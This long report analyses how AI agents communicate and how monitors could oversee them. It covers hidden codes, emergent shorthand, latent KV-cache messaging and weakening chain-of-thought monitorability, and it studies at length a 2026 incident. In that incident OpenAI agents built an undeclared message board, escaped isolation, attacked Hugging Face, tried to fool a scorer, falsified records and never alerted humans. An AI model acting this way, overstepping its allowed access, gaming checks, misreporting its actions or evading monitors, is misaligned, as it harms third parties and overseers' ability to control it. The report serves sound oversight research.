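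Probes can give an earlier warning, but they require access to the activations of every agent in the group. Developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone who runs open-weight models, but a company that rents a closed model over the internet does not. A monitor of agents from several companies can observe only their behaviour. According to Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, such a monitor can do no better than chance if the agents exchange hidden information slowly enough.

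### Who could know the code

Text written for people can carry hidden content too. Dana's confirmation could contain a signal for an agent that later sorts her inbox, and she would be no more likely to notice it than a monitor would. A human reader can spot a wrong date but offers almost no protection against a well-hidden message. The lack of a human reader is therefore a good reason to check agent messages for ordinary errors, but a weak reason to check them more strictly than text for people when looking for hidden messages.

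Whether the recipient could know the code matters more. Dana doesn't know one, and somebody would have to teach it to her. Two agents could share a code that no human reader knows, because it was in their instructions, they wrote it in their notes, or they run on the same model. Almost every agent message goes to a recipient that could share a code, while output written for people reaches such a recipient only if an agent also reads it. This supports stricter oversight of agent messages, but also of emails, web pages and shared documents that both people and agents read.

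Reading more of the messages between agents catches careless leaks and open agreements, but not a code that leaves the text's statistics unchanged. To guard against hidden messages, a company would do better to make its agents use fixed forms where it can, record what information each agent had when it wrote, and rerun a random sample of exchanges. The forms matter most where messages leave the company, because the company can't rerun or look inside the agents that receive them.

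How much effort this deserves depends on how often agents hide messages in practice. The evidence that they can comes from laboratory studies, in which researchers usually supplied the code or told the agents to collude. None of these studies documents agents in ordinary use hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The closest real case that the University of Oxford mentions is from July 2026. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found an unapproved way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face together. A company can find an undeclared channel like the one they used by looking for unexpected connections between its agents, without decoding anything.

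The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that hiding doesn't happen, since nobody would detect a perfectly hidden message. But when the agents in Anthropic's pricing experiment had a private channel, they wrote their agreement in plain words, and when they didn't, they matched prices without any messages. Agents that can collude this easily have little need for a code. That could change if developers train agents to avoid whatever a monitor flags. Mohsin and Rahman note that hidden messages have already emerged in an experiment that trained agents against an overseer. For now, Dana's subagent is much more likely to reveal her price limit to the hotel openly than in a hidden message.

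## Messages people cannot understand

Agents can make their messages unreadable without hiding anything. They may write in a shorthand that only their team knows, or exchange a model's internal numbers instead of words. An auditor who opens the log can see that one agent wrote to another, but not what the message means.

Suppose Dana's travel agents have booked hundreds of rooms, and the orchestrator now writes "MUC, 1 night, 180, soft" to the hotel subagent. In the agents' shared notes, "soft" means refundable, but an auditor might think it means that the €180 limit is flexible. A monitor that checks for the word "refundable" would flag the instruction even though nothing is missing, and after a few hundred such false alarms people would probably stop looking at them.

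### Shorthand in simulated towns

The best-known example comes from Emergence, a New York company that develops agents. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes how the company ran eight simulated towns, each with ten agents, for 16 days. The agents could move between more than 34 locations, read real news and use more than 120 tools. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth mixed several. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions, but within days Emergence's researchers could not follow many of the messages in some towns.

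| Model | Messages the researchers could not understand, at the peak |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Medium 3.5 | Under 5% for almost the whole run |

The town that ran on Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day.

The researchers could work out what some of the new phrases meant. GPT agents used "clean null" 863 times to mean a confirmed absence of a signal, which they treated as evidence. Claude agents used "name-first" 1,065 times to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it. In the mixed town, "cold read" appeared 1,472 times and meant an independent check that settled a dispute. The most popular phrase, a warning that "the ledger remembers" what an agent has done, appeared about 5,000 times.

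SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) notes that these towns had a central bank and a reputation system, which gave the agents many reasons to talk about trust. It attributes the warning about the ledger to an agent running on a Mistral model. The messages in Mistral's town stayed almost entirely readable, so a catchphrase can apparently spread widely without making messages hard to follow.

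The Guardian reported the findings on 15 September 2026. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read transcripts, which reminded him of *Finnegans Wake*. He found a mixture of poetic language, technical language and ordinary metaphor. One Claude agent, for example, described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time".

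SmarterArticles argues that such sentences are compressed rather than secret. A "cold" reader is an independent one, so the sentence means that a paper improved through three independent reviews. But according to Fernández de Lis, the researchers could not decipher "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". SmarterArticles points out that you can look up its parts: demurrage is a charge for holding an asset, and to ghost someone is to ignore them. You still can't tell from these definitions what the other agents were meant to do.

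Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied shared vocabularies for twenty years, also cautions in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that nobody has shown that Emergence's agents invented an entirely new language or hid their conversations on purpose. In his simulations, simple agents met in pairs, proposed names for things and learned from each meeting. The whole group could settle on one word without a leader or a plan. People did the same in an experiment that paid them when they and a partner gave a face the same name. When the network limited who met whom, separate groups could keep different names. Agent teams within one company might therefore develop their own dialects.

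The percentages are weak evidence about particular models. Emergence tries to make its towns differ only in the model. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes an earlier round in which every town had the same ten roles, from engineer to conflict mediator, and the same rules, including a ban on deception. But in the later experiment Emergence ran each town only once, so part of the gap between Gemini and Mistral could be chance. As of late September, the company had not released the full transcripts that others would need to check its figures. The figures also depend on how much context the reader has, because anyone who first opened a long-running team's chat on day ten would miss some of the references.

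Oversight depends less on whether the agents meant to exclude people than on whether a reader can learn their language, and often a reader can. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes "Claudish", the dense English that coding agents use, with expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". Newcomers find it surprisingly hard, but people who spend time with the agents learn to understand it immediately. An auditor could learn in the same way that "soft" means refundable, or a company could make its agents keep a glossary.

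### Codes that agents build under pressure

Agents can go further than jargon when lengthy communication hurts their results. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes GlossoGen, a platform for studying how agents' language changes. In one of its scenarios, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours falls ill. One agent can see the symptoms and another, a doctor, knows the treatments. The longer they take to communicate, the sicker the alien gets. The agents repeat the task many times with different symptoms.

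In this scenario, some agents developed codes that were no longer English. According to *GlossoGen* (2026), this required a capable model, a limit on communication, and time after each emergency for the agents to discuss what had gone wrong. The codes had rules for building new expressions, so they were more than lists of abbreviations. New agents could learn them, and sometimes models too weak to invent such a code could learn one too.

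That last result is encouraging for monitoring, because an AI monitor might learn a team's code from the log, as a new teammate does. But a person reviewing the monitor's flags would have to trust its translation. It would be simpler to avoid the conditions that produce codes. If Dana's employer caps the length of agent messages to save money, its agents have a reason to invent shorthand, and the employer may lose some of the savings when someone has to investigate a booking.

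### How agents can exchange numbers instead of words

Latent communication does away with language altogether. To see how it works, it helps to know what a model does when it writes normally.

A language model turns each token it reads into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which adjusts them based on earlier tokens. At every layer, the model saves some of its results, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. After the last layer, the model uses the newest vector to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. Most of the information in the vector is lost at this step. If the token is part of a message, the receiving agent has to turn it back into a vector and build its own cache.

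Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, remove the words between agents. Their method, LatentMAS, works as follows:

1. The first agent reads the question and its instructions in the ordinary way.
2. Instead of picking a token, it takes the vector *h* from its last layer and uses it as its next input. Vectors at the end of the model have different statistics from those at the start, so the agent first multiplies *h* by a fixed matrix *W*, which gives the new input *e* = *hW*.
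3. It repeats this for a set number of steps, up to 80.
4. It hands its KV cache, from all layers, to the next agent, which places it in front of its own cache. The second agent can then continue as if it had read and thought everything the first one did.
5. The other agents do the same, and only the last one writes text.

The matrix comes from tables the model already contains, so the method needs no extra training, but it only works if the agents' numbers mean the same thing. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) likewise uses four copies of one model. Researchers used to connect different models by training an adapter for each pair. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) instead blends one model's cache into another's with a simple weighted average. This made the receiving model up to 8.6 percentage points more accurate than it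 was alone.

### Faster, and slightly more accurate

Zou and colleagues presented LatentMAS at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They tested it on nine sets of questions in maths, science, medicine, common sense and programming. The agents ran on five small open-weight models: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion. They compared LatentMAS with a single model and with two kinds of team whose agents exchanged text. In one, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in sequence. In the other, three agents specialising in code, maths and science each answered, and a fourth combined their answers.

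The latent teams produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens than the text teams and finished about four times as fast. The paper's best-known accuracy figure, a gain of up to 14.6%, is relative to a single model. Compared with teams that wrote text, the average gain was 2.8% for teams working in sequence and 4.6% for teams with experts. Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, gives the 14.6% right after a comparison with text-based agents, so readers could easily conclude that the gain came from dropping words.

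Some results for the largest model, with agents working in sequence, show where the gains came from:

| Test | Single model | Team using text | Latent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 92.6% in 338 s | 95.9% in 5,125 s | 95.6% in 1,136 s |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 83.7% in 536 s | 93.8% in 3,729 s | 95.2% in 1,952 s |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64.7% in 1,360 s | 80.3% in 4,142 s | 80.7% in 1,420 s |
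| Programming (HumanEval-Plus) | 76.8% in 1,084 s | 81.1% in 4,062 s | 86.5% in 1,285 s |

On the medical questions, working as a team raised accuracy by 15.6 points, and replacing written messages with latent communication added another 0.4. Programming was the only one of the four tests where latent communication made a large difference to accuracy. The latent team was slower than the single model on all four, so latent communication mainly makes teamwork more efficient.

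Zou and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how models represent concepts, that one latent step could carry as much information as 236 to 471 tokens in the Qwen models. But in practice the agents became only about four times as fast. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) found a smaller gain. A team of agents running on the smallest of the Qwen models took an estimated 2.4 seconds with latent communication and 3.0 seconds with text. The latent agents also passed on an average of 279 megabytes of cache per task. A company that ran 1,000 such tasks a week and kept what its agents exchanged would store about 279 gigabytes a week, compared with a few megabytes of text.

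No deployed system seems to work this way yet. Scribner reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in December 2026 that agents were starting to communicate like this, but Smith named no system, and the known examples come from controlled experiments. Microsoft's draft code of conduct would forbid the company's own models from doing so. To use latent communication, a company also needs access to the models' internals, as it does for probes. Dana's employer could therefore use it between its own subagents if they ran on an open-weight model, but not with the hotel chain's agent.

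People can partly inspect latent messages. Zou and colleagues built a "debug mode" that converts an agent's latent thoughts into readable text. They also found that the vectors lay in nearly the same region as those of ordinary written answers, which suggests that the latent thoughts somewhat resemble written language. But a rough resemblance doesn't guarantee an accurate translation. If a translation kept the hotel, the date and the price but omitted "refundable", it would still look correct to a reader.

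### Reasoning that models no longer write out

A latent message at least leaves a record that someone could try to translate, whereas a model that solves a problem without writing out its reasoning usually leaves only the answer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. Its report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. AISI used maths problems to measure how much models can do without writing out their working. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

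AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to do this, the test doesn't show how often they leave things out on their own. Recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions, which is the kind of monitor a company has to rely on if it can't read what its agents write.

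OpenAI's own findings are similar. *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company expected its monitors to catch less of Astra's bad behaviour from its chain of thought than they had with older models. OpenAI wrote that if the trend continued, it would lose confidence in its current ability to detect such behaviour. It also found that Astra could do more tasks without written reasoning and had more control over what it wrote. Eadicicco adds that writing out its reasoning makes a model slower and more expensive to run, which gives developers a commercial reason to let it skip this step.

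A subagent can skip writing a chain of thought, but it has to tell the orchestrator something, or the orchestrator can't use its work. As models write out less of their reasoning, messages between agents may become the main text left for a monitor to read, which makes it more important to keep them readable.

### Should agents have to write plainly?

A plain-language rule would change little in output that people read, because readers already ask about what they don't understand, as Dana will if her confirmation is unclear. Nobody asks what "soft" means in an instruction that only a subagent reads, so messages between agents need this rule more.

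AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things a monitor should be able to detect. All of them are easier to find when agents write in plain language that the monitor understands. Schmidt Sciences says readable messages also help people see how a team reached an answer, and let a person take over from an agent partway through. If Dana's flight is cancelled at midnight and the orchestrator gets stuck, someone at the travel desk needs to be able to use the trip file.

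Banning latent communication would mostly make agents slower. Suppose Dana's request takes 60 seconds, of which the agents spend 20 writing and reading messages and 40 waiting for airline and hotel databases. Communicating four times as fast would cut the 20 seconds to 5 and the total to 45. With the smaller gain in *When Latent Agents Lie*, the total would be about 56. Few travellers would notice either difference. A team of agents that spends days on a mathematical proof, with little to wait for, would lose much more time. Accuracy would fall by a few percent on average if Zou and colleagues' results hold for larger models, which they didn't test. Banning only shorthand would have smaller drawbacks, since it would just make messages longer.

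Developers can probably enforce such a rule in training. In 2017, Facebook let two negotiating agents learn from each other without rewarding them for proper English, and their messages turned into repetitive strings. According to SmarterArticles, the researchers then changed the training so that the agents kept writing like people, but newspapers wrongly reported that the company had shut down a secret language in fear. A company that uses agents but doesn't train them could check messages during use. It could give a sample to a model that isn't on the team and hasn't seen the team's notes, and ask it to identify the request in each message. If that model couldn't find the word "refundable" or an equivalent in the hotel instruction, the orchestrator would have to rewrite it.

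A more serious objection is that readable text may not show what a model is doing. The agent that looked for a test favouring Rust made a proposal that sounded fair, and the flight subagent reported that a fare was refundable without ever checking. Even a chain of thought may not be the process that produced the answer. Jacob Andreas of MIT, quoted by Eadicicco, says that researchers have several theories of how written reasoning works and aren't sure which are correct.

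The strength of this objection depends on what the monitor wants to learn. An instruction is good evidence of what the recipient has been asked to do, because the recipient acts on that text. Unless the two agents share a hidden code, a monitor can tell an instruction to book a non-refundable room from an instruction to book a refundable one. A report is weaker evidence because it can be false, but a monitor can check a clear claim against the booking page. A stated motive is the weakest evidence because the monitor may have nothing to check it against. A plain-language rule would therefore help a monitor catch wrong instructions and false reports much more than bad intentions.

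If the rule made agents write plainly to each other but let a single model reason silently, a company could also avoid it by merging its agents into one model. Four copies of one model that pass their caches along and write a single answer are hard to distinguish from one model that thinks for a long time before it answers. AISI's results suggest that single models can do more and more of the work silently. The rule would be harder to avoid if it applied to actions as well as messages. For instance, before the hotel subagent paid for the room, it would have to state plainly what it was booking, on what terms, and where it had checked them.

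## The OpenAI message board of 2026: what was seen and missed

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 organised the attack on an undeclared message board they had built. OpenAI and outside investigators later examined what the agents wrote, reasoned and did, so we can work out which kinds of oversight would have caught them.

The channel was a shared software storage service, which agents used to install programs. OpenAI had given them access to it, so they could leave notes there without breaking in. The first notes came from agents in training. Most of the later ones came from agents taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified security flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents, each in a closed environment without internet access. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

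Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents gained access to Hugging Face's production systems and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking others for a missing file | No alarm |
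| About 26 May | Some reached the internet, partly with help from the notes | An internal team noticed the board and the internet access |
| 27 June | Some scanned the internal network | Responders identified the board but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy use made the storage service fail | Responders took it offline and closed some security gaps |
| 8 July | They started a new board on the rebuilt service | No alarm |
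| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | No alarm |
| 19 July | They attacked OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alarm, and staff began stopping the test |

Staff had noticed the board twice by the end of June. But in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know it existed or why it mattered. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had detected anything. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

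### What the agents wrote

The note of 12 May was in plain English and ended "upload if found!" Anyone who read it would have understood it, and might have thought it harmless. By July the agents wrote in a shorthand full of task numbers and abbreviations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found many messages hard to interpret without context, but other agents seemed to understand them immediately.

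The messages were written in jargon rather than hidden by steganography, and people missed them because nobody expected messages where they were stored. The part of the storage service that held the main board contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million belonged to the board, and most of those were fragments of files that agents had split up to share.

Three hours after the main board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify, just over half shared information or ideas, and just over a quarter were questions or requests.

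The board soon had something like an orchestrator, although nobody had appointed one. The agent that founded the board passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. While the newer agent was active, it sent about 10% of assignments on the board, and some recipients delegated parts of their work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with the newer agent.

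The message board also helped spread a mistake. The agents quickly found a way to work out the expected answer to any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They had taken this idea from the paper that describes ExploitGym. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, but OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed.

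The attack grew out of this search. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An AI reviewed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that this was the main motive of about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check the analysis in detail, and the two motives often overlapped.

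The mistake spread through a central agent, as *From Spark to Fire* would predict, but the board also corrected some errors. When one agent predicted that many agents' environments would restart at a certain time, the others soon saw that it was wrong, because they could test it by waiting. Their belief about the scorer was harder to test, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. To spot the mistake about the scorer, a monitor that read every message would also have needed to know how OpenAI had configured the test.

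### Agents that knew and didn't report it

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its chain of thought that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack went beyond its instructions but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined.

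Some agents even gave up their own chance of success by running experiments that could end their runs or ruin their tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. Other agents recruited and sometimes pressured them. One agent that had promised to take part tried to delay, although it had earlier reasoned that "we should obey collective". This supports Anderson's argument that tests of single agents can miss what a group will do, since an agent tested alone has no peers to make sacrifices for.

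The agents also sometimes restrained each other. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another objected that this would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. Yet the agents were already using a computer they had broken into, and the board went on to organise the attack, so an agent that objects to one harmful step may still help with others.

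No agent alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of runs and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, as if it were an authority. Hundreds of agents read these messages, but that did not make up for the lack of a human reader.

OpenAI could give agents a way to report problems to staff, but this alone would probably have produced few reports. Agents that said they couldn't report anything did not look for a way, and most never thought of it.

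### Impossible tasks, long runs and training

The agents mostly turned to the board when they were stuck. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The agent that left the first note in May also couldn't complete its task, because the task depended on a file the agent couldn't reach.

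Removing unsolvable tasks would have taken away much of the reason to use the board, without anyone having to read the messages. But it is hard to know which tasks are unsolvable. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into through the intended flaw, a larger share than the 22% that no model had solved. OpenAI says it can't catch every faulty task in training runs of this size.

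The longer an agent could reason about a task, the more likely it was to use the board. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem in another setting. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and paused access to the model. Persistence helps a model solve hard problems, but also gives it more chances to do something unwanted.

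OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, which lets a model start a few subagents and exchange information with them. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channel when the tool was switched off, and training made the problem worse by reinforcing this. OpenAI believes the agents had learned from using the official tool that cooperation helps, and then cooperated where they shouldn't have.

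The company later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. The rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, had risen sharply. A monitor would have had to judge how serious each case was to notice this trend, because counting the messages would have shown almost no change.

The model's training may also explain why the board came back so quickly. OpenAI erased the messages when it replaced the storage service on 6 July, but within two days agents running on the research model had found another way to leave notes and started a new board. OpenAI had trained that model while the old board was in use, so the model may have learned to look for such channels, and closing one would not remove that habit.

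OpenAI concludes that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic". The incident fits that view, since the agents that caused the trouble had separate tasks and no reason to talk to each other. But if OpenAI is right about where their habit of communicating came from, encouraging agents to cooperate through an official channel can also make them more likely to use undeclared ones.

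### Four ways to catch it

The first clear warning that each kind of oversight could have given came at a very different time:

| Oversight | First clear warning | Time before the breach began |
|---|---|---|
| Reading official agent messages | None | None |
| Reading chains of thought | Date not given | More than a day, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Watching actions | Alarm about the network scan on 27 June | 14 days |
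| Escalating what staff had seen | Internal team notices the board in late May | Over six weeks |

These agents were supposed to work alone, so they had no official messages to monitor. A company that monitored only the messages between its orchestrators and subagents would have missed the whole exchange.

Suppose Dana's employer runs a separate team of travel agents for each employee, and all the teams can edit a shared list of hotel codes. An agent that can't open a fare database might write "Does anyone have a login?" in the list. A monitor that reads only the messages within each team would miss the request. To find channels like this, the employer would have to list every place where agents from different teams can both read and write. It could then check whether each place's contents fit its purpose.

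Such a check would have worked well on OpenAI's storage service. Wijk and colleagues estimated that, excluding the board's own entries, fewer than 5% of the entries in that part of the service looked like ordinary use. Someone reading the board could have seen agents exchanging attack methods on 26 June. On 10 July, about 19 hours before the breach began, an agent posted working login credentials for Hugging Face. But the agents also used other channels, including an earlier board in a different part of the service and storage outside OpenAI, so monitoring the main board would not have revealed everything.

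The agents' chains of thought contained the clearest evidence. In them, agents wrote openly about cheating and acting outside their instructions. They often discussed getting past automatic security checks, but hardly ever hiding from people. OpenAI already monitored chains of thought, but mainly when its own staff used models for coding. It says the monitoring it had added by the time of its report would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

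This estimate comes only from the company, which made it after studying the incident. The report gives no false alarm rate for the new monitoring. The estimate is still plausible because the agents' reasoning was so explicit. Future incidents may be harder to catch this way if models write out less of their reasoning.

Every alarm in June and July was set off by something the agents did: the network scan, the failure of the storage service and unusual activity on internal accounts. But no alarm sounded during the attack on Hugging Face. The alarm on 19 July was set off by a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, six days after the Hugging Face breach ended. Monitoring actions works only where there are sensors, and OpenAI had too few in its research systems.

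Action records can also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents falsified small parts of their own action records, though OpenAI reports that no attempt it saw affected the logs its monitors read.

OpenAI's products have stronger safeguards than its research systems had. In Codex, a second model can review actions that need special permission before the agent takes them. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. In a separate test, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software used in its products, and the model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell by more than 99%.

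These results are preliminary, and a flag doesn't always stop an action. The reviewer may block a risky action or only ask the user to confirm it, and users may approve it, as most of Anthropic's testers did. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI could have prevented much of the harm by checking the agents' actions, even without finding the board. They also suggest that the danger was greatest in the company's own research, where it had deliberately removed the protections its customers get.

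Escalation would have given the earliest warning and required no new technology, but it would have helped only if someone had then stopped the agents. On 27 June the responders worked out that agents were using the storage service as a message board and as a route into the network, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator access and treated it as a security problem. They fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and tests resumed two days later.

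The staff therefore had much of the information that a monitor of agent messages would have given them. They lacked a rule that made unexpected communication between agents a reason to stop. Without such a rule, stricter monitoring might only have given them more warnings to set aside.

### How much the investigators could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received roughly 1,300 records, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, which was too much for them to read themselves, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. The analysis used about $400,000 in API credits for model access, or about $300 per record. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR took no other payment.

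The AI analysts were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. One analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had made the incident sound too serious, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

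The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysts lied to them, but could not rule it out. An AI monitor that reads messages between agents could have the same weakness and accept the agents' justifications for their behaviour. It might help to run the monitor on a different model from the agents, which Anderson recommends for other reasons.

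OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. They covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their records dated from 7 July or later. They did not investigate the boards in May, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. They could not run the research model that led the attack, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

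The first 285 or so records that OpenAI selected for the investigators covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. After the investigators pointed out the gap, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set, in which they could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had sent them. They learned only after this last delivery that agents had falsified records, so an outside audit based on OpenAI's first selection would have missed the falsification.

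The figures for how many agents and messages were involved are fairly reliable. The claims about the agents' motives are less certain because they are based largely on the AI analysts' judgement. In this investigation, nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that its new monitoring would have stopped the attack.

### What OpenAI monitors now

OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. The monitors check the model's reasoning, actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get around security. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which probes come first, a second model then reviews the agent's behaviour, and further AI agents investigate before people respond.

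The company also isolates risky tests more thoroughly and has removed the storage service from the environments where the agents ran. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines closed environments during research with close monitoring of internal use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring, fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which someone tries to make a model misbehave. Most of these measures concern what agents think, do and can reach, rather than the messages they send each other.

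The changes take resources from other work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, according to the newsletter thezvi. In August, OpenAI's largest training runs were still on hold until it had better safeguards.

The biggest change may be in how OpenAI responds to alarms. On 19 July, responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the security tool's alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

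OpenAI is also writing a list of events that staff must escalate, which will include unauthorised coordination between agents. On 27 June, the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff paged by such an alert could keep the test running only if they showed that the alert was false.

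## What stricter monitoring costs

The monitoring that OpenAI added after the attack on Hugging Face uses computing power that could have gone to training, and someone on call has to spend time on each serious alert. Stricter monitoring of agents' messages takes computing power and staff time at any company. It also slows the agents down and collects private information in one place. If a company uses the monitor in training, its models may learn to hide what the monitor looks for.

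### Computing

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. Such a monitor can cost as much per token as the agent it watches, and it also needs context, such as Dana's original request. If it reread the whole conversation for each new message, checking eight messages of equal length would cost as much as reading 36, and checking 1,000 would cost as much as reading about 500,000. Keeping the monitor's KV cache between messages avoids most of this extra cost.

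Probes need much less computation because they use numbers that the agent's model has already computed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that detects people using a model for hacking. It was built for Beam, a model from the researchers' employer, Reflection AI. When the probe shared four chips with Beam and 64 people used the model at once, Beam's output fell by 4.8%. Running the probe on a separate fifth chip reduced the loss to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's summary, but the extra chip meant that output per chip fell by about 20%.

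The probe was also more accurate than Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with Kimi K3's 72.7%, when both had thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. However, Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on about a million labelled passages, and they note that each further kind of harm will need its own data. A probe for missing booking conditions would need a new set of labelled examples.

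*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives some prices for monitors that read text, based on a system that looks for attacks on computer networks. Having a language model judge one alert cost about $0.0008 with a small model and $0.009 with Gemini 4. At those prices, reading 10 million agent messages a day would cost about $8,000 a day with the small model or $90,000 with Gemini 4. This is a rough estimate, since agent messages may be longer or shorter than security alerts.

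### Delay

Alfano and colleagues held back each piece of text until the probe had scored it. On shared chips, this raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds, an increase that a person chatting with the model would hardly notice. The language models in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* took longer. The small one took 0.9 seconds and Gemini 4 took 6.1 seconds.

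These delays add up when agents wait for each other. Suppose Dana's request takes 60 seconds and involves eight messages in sequence. Checking all eight with Gemini 4 would add 49 seconds, while checking only the confirmation she reads would add 6. Equally strict monitoring therefore adds more delay to agent messages than to human-facing output, because each task involves more agent messages.

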